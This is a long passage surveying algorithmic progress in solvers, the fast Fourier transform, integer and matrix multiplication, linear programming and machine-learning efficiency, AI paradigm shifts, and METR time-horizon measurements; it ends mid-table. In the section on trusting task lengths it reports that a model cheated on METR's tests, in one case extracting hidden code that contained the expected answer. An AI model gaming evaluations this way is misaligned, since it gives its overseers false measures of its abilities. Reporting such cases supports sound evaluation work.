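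For *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch and colleagues ran old and new solvers on the same problems. Better algorithms made mixed-integer solvers about 50 times as fast on average, and better hardware added a factor of about 20. Software therefore doubled speed roughly every three and a half years, and hardware every four and a half. These averages understate the progress because they leave out problems that the old solvers could not finish. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. It attributes the gain to decades of small improvements to many parts of the solvers rather than to any single technique.

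Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared software and hardware more directly. A SAT solver looks for true and false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. The team gave six solvers 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each, on both a 1999 computer with a 467-megahertz Pentium III and a 2019 server.

| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
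|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, slightly more than the 80 solved by the old solvers on the new computer. New solvers on the new computer averaged 191, so improving both software and hardware helped much more than improving either alone. Some newer techniques take advantage of modern hardware, which may partly explain this.

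All six solvers belong to one paradigm. When they reach a contradiction, they identify the choices that caused it and record a new condition that prevents them from repeating the mistake. This approach replaced an older one around 2000, in what specialists call a revolution, and the gains since then have come from refining it.

Solvers may be a favourable case. Katja Grace's 2013 review, summarised in Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), covered chess, Go, physics simulations, mixed-integer programming and SAT. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, and they came fairly smoothly. But Grace called the estimates optimistic, because people tend to notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast. SAT solvers compete in regular contests and companies sell mixed-integer solvers, advantages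 that most of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families lack.

### The fast Fourier transform

A Fourier transform works out which frequencies make up a signal, and medical scanners, phones and audio software all depend on it. Calculating n frequencies directly from n samples takes about n² steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which splits the samples into two halves, transforms each half separately and combines the results in about n steps. It transforms each half by splitting it again in the same way, so the full calculation takes log₂ n rounds of about n steps. For a million samples, that means about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, a 50,000-fold reduction.

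For the next 61 years, n log n remained the best general bound. Mathematicians could prove it was the minimum only under added assumptions, such as Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 condition that the calculation use no constant larger than 1.

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that computes the Fourier transform of n samples in about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 10^−13. For a million samples, ignoring constant factors, it would save about three steps in every ten trillion compared with an n log n algorithm. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) called the result amazing but of no practical value for now.

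On 24 November OpenAI proved a far stronger result. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that it applies to linear circuits, the standard theoretical model of such calculations, in which each step multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds them. In this model, about n√(log n) steps are both sufficient and necessary, up to a tiny power of the logarithm. OpenAI wrote the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

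The proof ends the theoretical plateau and also limits how fast any later algorithm can be. Going from n log₂ n steps to n√(log₂ n) divides the work by √(log₂ n), which for a million samples is roughly 4.5. An ideal program would therefore run no more than four or five times as fast as the FFT, whereas the FFT itself brought a 50,000-fold gain in 1965.

Users are unlikely to get even that much. Suppose the new method's constant factor is ten times as large as the old one's. The new method then takes 10n√(log₂ n) steps, compared with n log₂ n for the old one, so it takes fewer steps only when √(log₂ n) exceeds 10. That requires a signal with more than 2^100 samples, or about 10^30. OpenAI gave no explicit constant, so the true threshold could be lower or much higher. These step counts also leave out the time spent moving data to and from memory, which is most of the running time in real programs.

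### Multiplication of integers and matrices

Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it outperforms the alternatives only on problems too large to arise in practice. In *What AI math is like*, vitalik.eth (2026) judges that most, but not all, recent AI-discovered algorithms are galactic, and explains how one of them multiplies very long whole numbers.

The multiplication method taught in schools takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. Faster methods treat each number's digits as a signal, apply an FFT, multiply the results point by point and transform back. This approach led to a bound of n log n log log n in 1971, and by 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven had reduced it to n log n, which most experts believed was the limit. For numbers a billion bits long, this improvement is less than a factor of five, ignoring constant factors.

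OpenAI's October algorithm goes below n log n by computing the FFT differently. It arranges the digits in a grid with many dimensions, whose side lengths are different prime numbers. It then performs small transforms along all the dimensions at once, and many of these steps combine into a simpler operation called a Walsh transform. A system of additions and subtractions makes large batches of Walsh transforms slightly faster, but only when there are many dimensions. A grid with ten different prime side lengths has at least about 6.5 billion entries, so the method saves little unless the numbers are enormous.

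The proposed integer multiplication algorithm has a bound of n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, with ε = 2^−182. To halve the number of steps relative to n log n, log₂ n would have to reach 2 to the power of 2^182, a number with more than 10^54 digits. Yet Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls this a "gobsmackingly enormous improvement". He is comparing it with earlier advances such as the one in 2007, which gained less than a factor of log log n. Any fixed positive power of log n exceeds that for large enough n. Theorists can therefore regard the discovery as the largest in half a century, even though it has no use in practical programming.

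A similar difficulty affects matrix multiplication, the main work of neural networks. The standard method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n tables. In October OpenAI lowered the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 9/4, and in November it proved that no algorithm can go lower, according to Aaronson's (2026) blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, going from n³ to n^(9/4) would reduce the work 512-fold if the constant factors were equal. But earlier record-holders, starting with one from 1990, had such large constant factors that Sherry and Thompson could find no implementation of any of them.

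Sherry and Thompson checked whether large constants are a common problem. In the 65 percent of their algorithm families where they could count the actual steps of the first and last algorithms, the constants had not grown systematically. Most of the older improvements were therefore real gains for users. The remaining families may have larger constants, because complicated algorithms are more likely to have them and their steps are harder to count.

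AI has at least ended the slowdown in theoretical discoveries. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from the October release alone. One concerns subset sum, the problem of choosing some of n numbers that add up to a given total. Since 1974 the best exact method had taken about 2^(0.5n) steps, and the new one takes about 2^(0.49n). For 100 numbers, that halves the number of steps, again ignoring constants.

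### Linear programming

Linear programming is the clearest example of how theoretical and practical progress can diverge. The constraints of a linear program define a many-sided shape, and the best solution lies at one of its corners. The simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the solution at each step. It is fast on ordinary problems, although the number of corners it visits can grow exponentially with problem size on specially constructed ones.

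In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that another approach, the ellipsoid method, never takes exponential time. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no implementation of it has performed well enough in practice, while versions of the simplex method without that guarantee have given astonishing results. A later family of algorithms, interior-point methods, is efficient in theory and in practice.

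In November 2026 OpenAI solved what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. The first solution is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Its number of arithmetic steps is limited by a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints, such as n³, however many digits the input numbers have. In earlier guarantees, the limit also grew with the number of digits.

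The second result, which Kalai (2026) also reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, concerns the distance between corners. In the 1950s Warren Hirsch asked whether a path of at most n − d edges always connects any two corners of a shape with n faces in d dimensions. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that needed about 5 percent more. Mathematicians still hoped for a polynomial limit, but OpenAI's model showed that there is none. The simplex method, like any other method that follows edges, can therefore need more than a polynomial number of steps even if it takes the shortest route.

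Neither result changes how quickly today's solvers handle an airline's schedule. The simplex method was already fast on such problems, though without a guarantee, and its newly proved weakness appears on problems that planners rarely face. The strongly polynomial algorithm may eventually lead to better software, but the ellipsoid method also had a theoretical guarantee of speed and was still slower than simplex in practice.

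### How fast machine learning became more efficient

In machine learning, algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a method needs to reach a given result. In an early estimate, Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to train a network to recognise images as well as AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving roughly every 16 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed hundreds of language models and found faster progress, with the computation needed for a given level of performance halving about every eight months, for a total gain of roughly 22,000-fold over about ten years to 2023. But they could not separate better methods from other advantages of the companies that built the models. Developers that can afford more computation often have better algorithms too, and one critic, Parker Whitfill,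 argued that correcting for this could make the estimate about ten times smaller.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as one from before 2017, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. The total was still below 100-fold after they added estimates from other research for improvements they had not tested.

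They then repeated the comparison at larger sizes. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, which read text one piece at a time. The transformer, introduced that year, lets a model relate all the pieces to one another at once. It was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at modest accuracy and 29 times at higher accuracy, and the advantage kept growing with the amount of computation. They extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023 and got the following breakdown.

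| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The second row covers a change in how developers divide extra computation between model size and training data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of it on larger models, and in 2022 a DeepMind team showed that training data should grow as fast as model size. The two changes of method account for 88 percent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. For a tiny model trained with 10^16 operations, the total gain could be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

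These results depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the experiments used less than 10^17 operations for LSTMs and up to 10^18 for transformers, but the researchers applied the results to scales up to about five orders of magnitude larger. Over that distance, a small error in either slope produces a large error in the result. Hardly anyone has tried to train very large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments also left out improvements in training data.

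### The part played by data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, directly tested how data affects pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

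The oldest collection contained only web pages that users of the forum Reddit had recommended. For the newest, developers trained a program to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han warn that such selection may matter less for large models, which have more room to store poor-quality text alongside the good. They also point out that most of the collections came from the same archive of the web, so developers were getting more out of a fixed stock and will eventually run short of improvements. Better recipes saved computation, and many also made it possible to train very large models without the process breaking down.

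Data and recipes together improved efficiency by 57 percent a year in these tests, or about 15-fold in six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold, so here too the separate gains overstate the combined improvement. The yearly rate is well below the roughly threefold gain that earlier analyses found, perhaps because the models were small and the tests easy.

Epoch AI's own best guess for 2026 is much higher, at about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold. Its estimate includes training after pretraining, which Gundlach and colleagues and Patel and Han left out. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2 from early 2019, though the two have broadly similar designs. Epoch AI finds this puzzling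 and thinks better data explains much of the gain.

### Falling prices for the same ability

Customers see algorithmic progress mainly as lower prices. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests had fallen five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms.

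That is close to several estimates for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, argues that the agreement is a coincidence. Training estimates concern the cost of building a model, while prices reflect the cost of running one. The essay attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, the small model kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability and took about 3 percent as much computation to train.

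Distillation needs a capable teacher model, and the 3 percent does not include the cost of training it. If the best models stopped improving, developers could keep making cheaper copies for a while but would have no better models to copy. Falling prices are therefore weak evidence that progress at the frontier would continue through a stall.

### A steady trend or a few jumps

A single invention can look like a steady trend if its benefit grows with scale. Suppose a new method reduces the computation needed by a factor of

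gain = a × C^b

where C is the amount of computation in a training run and a and b are constants. If developers increase C by a factor g every year, the gain grows by a factor of g^b every year, although nobody has invented anything new. Gundlach and colleagues take g to be 4.1 and find that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM then grows by about 63 percent a year, which implies that b is about 0.35. Measured against an ordinary transformer from the start of the period, the same models would show no growth at all.

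On this account, progress in language models resembles progress in Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families more than progress in mixed-integer solvers, because a rare change of method supplied most of the gain. That gain arrived over several years as budgets grew. If budgets stopped growing, this part of the trend would stop too, even if researchers worked as hard as before.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large training runs but suggests a different reason. Researchers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected budgets to keep growing. With fixed budgets, they might have found methods that suited small runs. Scale also may not explain all recent progress. Epoch AI observes that AI abilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is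 the more likely cause.

The evidence therefore supports a mixture of one very large jump in 2017, a smaller one in 2022 and steady work on data, in proportions that nobody has measured at full scale. The jumps are hard to recognise when they happen. A method whose advantage grows with scale may look ordinary in a small experiment, or even worse than the method it could replace, so researchers without large computers can miss it.

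## Changes of method in AI, 1974 to 2026

AI research has lost much of its funding twice, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 2000, in periods researchers call AI winters. If AI's capabilities also plateaued during these periods, the field has already waited years for a new method to replace a stalled one. But since 2012, new methods have followed one another quickly, and the latest appeared before most reports that the previous one was slowing.

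### The AI winters

In the 1960s researchers promised programs that would translate languages and hold conversations. The mathematician James Lighthill told the British government in 1973 that the researchers had not delivered, and most British universities lost their funding for AI. The American military's research agency cut its AI spending too. Funding returned around 1980 with expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. But each new situation required more rules, and the programs failed on unforeseen cases. The market for Lisp Machines collapsed in 1987, and investors and governments cut funding again.

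Critics of smooth forecasts cite the winters as proof that the flat stretch between two S-curves can last for decades. Their opponents reply that neither winter lasted that long, and that neither is easy to see in a graph of computer chess. Chess ratings are based on results. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91. The best programs had ratings of about 1,500 in 1967, 2,000 in the late 1970s, 2,250 in 1983 and 2,550 by the end of the 1980s. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2,800. That is an average gain of 43 points a year for 30 years, with no long halt in either winter.

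Chess is weak evidence about AI as a whole, because faster hardware probably explains most of the improvement in chess programs through the AI winters. The strongest programs all used the same basic method: they searched huge numbers of possible continuations and scored the resulting positions. Belle, a leading machine of the early 1980s, examined about 160,000 positions a second, and Deep Blue examined about 200 million, roughly ten doublings. If speed alone accounted for the 550 rating points between them, each doubling added about 53 points, close to the usual rule of thumb.

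Translation and conversation had no accepted yearly score in those decades, so nobody can measure how little they progressed. Some narrower work clearly advanced. Speech recognition improved during the second winter, after researchers replaced hand-written rules with statistical models of recorded speech. In 1986 researchers popularised backpropagation, a method that works out how much each weight in a neural network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. By about 2000, networks trained this way were reading more than a tenth of the cheques written in the United States.

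Funding and confidence therefore plateaued during the winters, and progress towards the field's most ambitious goals probably did too, but some of AI's abilities kept improving. The wait for those goals was longer than either winter. Networks trained by backpropagation took about 25 years to become the standard method for recognising objects and speech, and longer to hold a useful conversation.

### Four changes of method since 2009

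Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, replaced methods in which people decided which features of a sound or image mattered. The table gives the dates of this change and the three that followed.

| Successor | What was slowing | First clear result | First wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning for speech | Accuracy on conversations, for about a decade | 2009–2011 | 2012, Android voice search |
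| Deep learning for images | Object recognition, for perhaps two or three years | 2012 | 2013, Google's photo search |
| Transformer | Nothing clearly | 2017 | 2019, Google Search |
| Pretraining at scale | Nothing clearly | 2018–2020 | 2022, ChatGPT |
| Reasoning models | Pretraining, but this is disputed | September 2024 | Early 2025, free chatbots |

Speech recognition is the best example of a rescue. Error rates on recorded telephone conversations hardly fell for about ten years in the 2000s. In 2011 a Microsoft team used a deep neural network to cut the share of words wrongly transcribed on one standard test from 27.4 to 18.5 percent, and error rates kept falling for several years. The basic method behind the network was already more than 20 years old.

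The evidence that image recognition had stalled is weaker. In the contest that AlexNet won in 2012, the best error rate fell from 28 to 26 percent in 2011, but two results are too few to establish a plateau. Scores in a separate contest for locating objects in pictures had barely risen for a couple of years, and networks like AlexNet soon raised them by about a third.

The transformer replaced a method that was still improving rather than one that had stalled, much as the transistor displaced the tube. Google had moved its translation service to LSTMs, the previous kind of network, only in late 2016, and its translations improved greatly. Seven months later, a Google team published the transformer, which translated better still and took less computation to train.

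Before pretraining, developers trained a separate model for each task on expensive hand-labelled examples. Pretraining needs only unlabelled text, and developers can then adapt one model to many tasks. OpenAI's first such model appeared in 2018 and the much larger GPT-3 in 2020. ChatGPT brought the method to the general public in November 2022, so even this fast change of method took more than four years to go from first result to mass use.

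### Whether pretraining had stalled in 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger models were disappointing the companies building them. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had reportedly improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

OpenAI had already released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Its developers train it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a difficult school mathematics exam, while its standard model, GPT-4o, solved 12 percent.

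Reports of weaker returns are hard to interpret because pretraining had always had diminishing returns. Researchers measure how badly a model predicts text by its loss, which falls with the computation C used in training roughly as

loss = E + A / C^0.15

where E is the part that no model can remove and A is a constant. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30 percent of the avoidable loss that remains. The next tenfold increase removes 30 percent of a smaller amount and costs ten times as much. Pretraining would have stalled in a stronger sense only if a large model had fallen well short of this curve, or if companies could no longer afford to move along it.

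OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Outsiders estimate that its pretraining used roughly ten times as much computation as GPT-4's. OpenAI's own test results let readers compare it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| School mathematics exam | 9% | 37% | 87% |
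| Repairing real software | 31% | 38% | 61% |

GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, so more pretraining still helped. But OpenAI charged 15 times as much per output token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and a much cheaper reasoning model beat GPT-4.5 on all three tests.

Another argument was that the disappointing models of 2024 came from hardware ordered much earlier, because developers decide to build a data centre a year or two before anyone sees the model it trains. Under the plans of the time, the largest training runs would grow about 50-fold by 2026, so even poor returns per tenfold increase could have added up to a large gain. It is unclear whether developers used the new hardware for such large runs, since Epoch AI has observed that recent models improved without much growth in training computation.

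Ge and colleagues' S-curve model treats pretraining and reasoning as two technologies whose effects multiply. It dates the bend in pretraining to 21 November 2024, while the news reports were appearing. This estimate depends on assuming an S-curve, and developers released few leading models without reasoning after that date.

Most likely, pretraining had become a poor investment compared with reasoning training but had not measurably stopped improving models. Developers moved to reasoning training without a gap and before any visible stall, so this case is weaker evidence than it looks that new paradigms rescue stalled trends.

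### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI used four measures to test whether progress had sped up. The first was its own index, which combines many AI tests on one scale. The second was the length of software tasks that a model can complete, and the third combined several mathematics tests. The fourth was WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

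Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. The second used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the third was a line whose slope could change at one date. The other five bent upwards by different amounts, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI used the logarithm of task length, so a straight line for that measure means exponential growth. None of the curves levelled off towards a ceiling, though the second and third could have shown a slowdown.

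Flexible curves nearly always fit past data better than simple ones, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early data, compared its predictions with the next six months of results, then added one more observation and repeated this. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On these, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast.

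The pattern fits a new method taking over, but it does not isolate the cause, because in the same few months developers expanded reinforcement learning, let models write out longer reasoning and used more computation on each answer. Several of the upward-bending curves also predicted individual measures well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

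### The S-curve fitted to task lengths

The data on task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits the curve

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

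where p is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The value h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If β is 1, the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time is only a quarter of h. A horizon of two hours says nothing about how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

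METR found in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge and colleagues objected in February 2026 that an S-curve with its inflection on 6 June 2025 fits the scores of the 15 leading models even better than an exponential. They aimed to show that the exponential forecasts were fragile, not to make a firm forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

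The comparison by Ge and colleagues favoured the S-curve because it measured errors in minutes. Predicting two minutes for a one-minute horizon is an error of one minute, but a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon is 16 minutes. The result therefore depended almost entirely on the newest models. METR fitted its curve to minimise proportional errors and gave every model equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

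The published figures limit how high the ceiling of their S-curve could be, because a logistic curve's inflection lies at half its ceiling. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the supposed inflection, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve typically missed the scores by only about five minutes, so half the ceiling was at most slightly more than GPT-5's horizon, and the ceiling cannot have been much above four and a half hours. The table shows what came next.

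| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The Opus 4.5 figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the Opus 4.6 figure from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR added Opus 4.5 to its results in December 2025, seven weeks before the S-curve paper appeared, but the paper's data did not include it. The Opus 4.5 result alone could not refute the curve because its margin of error was wide, whereas the whole interval for Opus 4.6 lies above the curve's ceiling.

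The two-part model of pretraining and reasoning lasted longer. It dated the bend in reasoning to June 2026 and gave nearly the same forecasts as METR's trend until July, after which its forecasts levelled off. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on a new set of tasks. According to the news report *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Those results show no sign of levelling off.

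Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below 40 hours, or about one working week. By March she thought this prediction far too conservative.

### How far to trust the task lengths

Recent scores are much less precise than the early ones. METR warns that its earlier set of tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and most of the human completion times in its new set are estimates. Cheating also makes the scores less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any earlier public model, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its score depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

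The doubling time is more dependable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. An error that affects all models equally raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR had hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which the available data could not rule out.

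Equal steps in task length also need not mean equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through this range in 2023 and 2024, when their horizons grew faster than their abilities. This effect cannot explain the even faster growth since then, because newer models have horizons well beyond 30 minutes.

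### The cost of reasoning training

In May 2025, TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* reported on an analysis by Josh You of Epoch AI. OpenAI had used ten times as much computation for the reasoning training of o3 as for that of o1, its predecessor of a few months earlier. If developers kept increasing this computation tenfold every few months, Josh You wrote, it would catch up with the largest total training budgets, perhaps within a year. Its growth would then fall from a thousandfold a year (tenfold every four months) to at most about fourfold, the rate at which those budgets grow. The headline says that progress will slow, but Josh You wrote only that it "may".

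The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reasoning training was also an inefficient use of computation. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1. In one, letting the model think 100 times as long raised its score on a mathematics exam from about 20 to 80 percent. In the other, 100 times as much reasoning training raised the score only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much training. Results for o3 followed the same pattern, and ten times as much reasoning training raised scores about as much as letting the model think three times as long.

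Ord then compared reasoning training with pretraining. Each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the last. Earlier estimates suggested that thinking about 1,000 times as long would give a similar gain. Reasoning training needs twice as many tenfold increases as longer thinking to achieve the same gain, so it would have to grow a millionfold. For a developer using a data centre with 200,000 chips, that would mean using a million data centres of the same size.

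The early gains were nevertheless a bargain, because reasoning training started from almost nothing. The table takes the cost of pretraining as 1.

| Reasoning training | Total training cost | Increase over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |

The first tenfold increase adds 9 percent to the bill, but the third multiplies it by 5.5. A chart from Elon Musk's xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord concluded that cheap gains from reasoning training were nearly over, and that later progress would rely more on longer thinking, which customers pay for every time they use a model.

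Both arguments are right about costs. No company can multiply its whole training budget by ten every few months, so the growth of reasoning training must have slowed once it made up a large share of that budget. Developers rarely publish how much they spend on reasoning training, so outsiders cannot date the slowdown precisely.

The expected slowdown in abilities did not follow, though the evidence was mixed at first. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that much more reasoning training and several very large training runs had produced no very large jumps in ability. He estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 over the longer run. He had thought it plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by then, more than three times GPT-5's.

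Progress in 2026 was at least as fast. In June, 13 months after You's analysis, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR judged it roughly on trend. In September METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal information. Its main finding, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that abilities had recently been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders cannot check this well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found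 most informative.

Ord's calculation could still be right about the methods of 2025. He held the method fixed and estimated the effect of more computation, so his calculation does not account for better training problems or more efficient reinforcement learning. He also relied largely on mathematics scores and on charts from which OpenAI had removed the horizontal-axis numbers. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI systems helping with AI research, which his calculation does not include. Some of the gains may also have come from longer thinking, as he predicted, but METR's horizons do not separate these causes.

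### Work that is harder to check

All these measures favour tasks with a right answer, the kind that reasoning training teaches best. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

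Requests that nobody could fulfil can distort the comparison, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose 15 percent of the tasks staff give a model are impossible as written. The model must then complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall, so its measured horizon will be short even if it is very capable. This could explain part of a 33-fold difference, but it would explain slow growth only if impossible requests had become more common.

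Other tests support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. In one task in METR's November update, models designed AI evaluations for its researchers to use. Faisal reports that METR considered none of the designs good enough. It did rate the work of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

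## Studies of many technologies at once

Computing and AI have had few stalls, and many of them involve the same chips and companies. Several research groups have looked for the pattern in larger samples of technologies, including lamps, batteries, chemicals and solar panels. Most found that technologies improve exponentially over several decades, but they disagree about how often progress pauses. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

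### Steps and long waits

In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis published a study of 14 technologies used for computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. They found that a technology's performance typically stayed level for years and then jumped, and that rival technologies sometimes overtook each other more than once. This contradicted textbooks, which taught managers that each technology follows a single S-curve and that a new one overtakes the old one once.

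*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012) extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets. For each year, Sood, James and colleagues recorded the best performance of any product on sale, measured by the quality that mattered most to buyers, such as pixels per square inch for monitors. They built a model that predicts how large the next improvement will be and how long it will take. The table gives its average predictions for five of the technologies.

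| Technology | Quality measured | Gain per step | Wait between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
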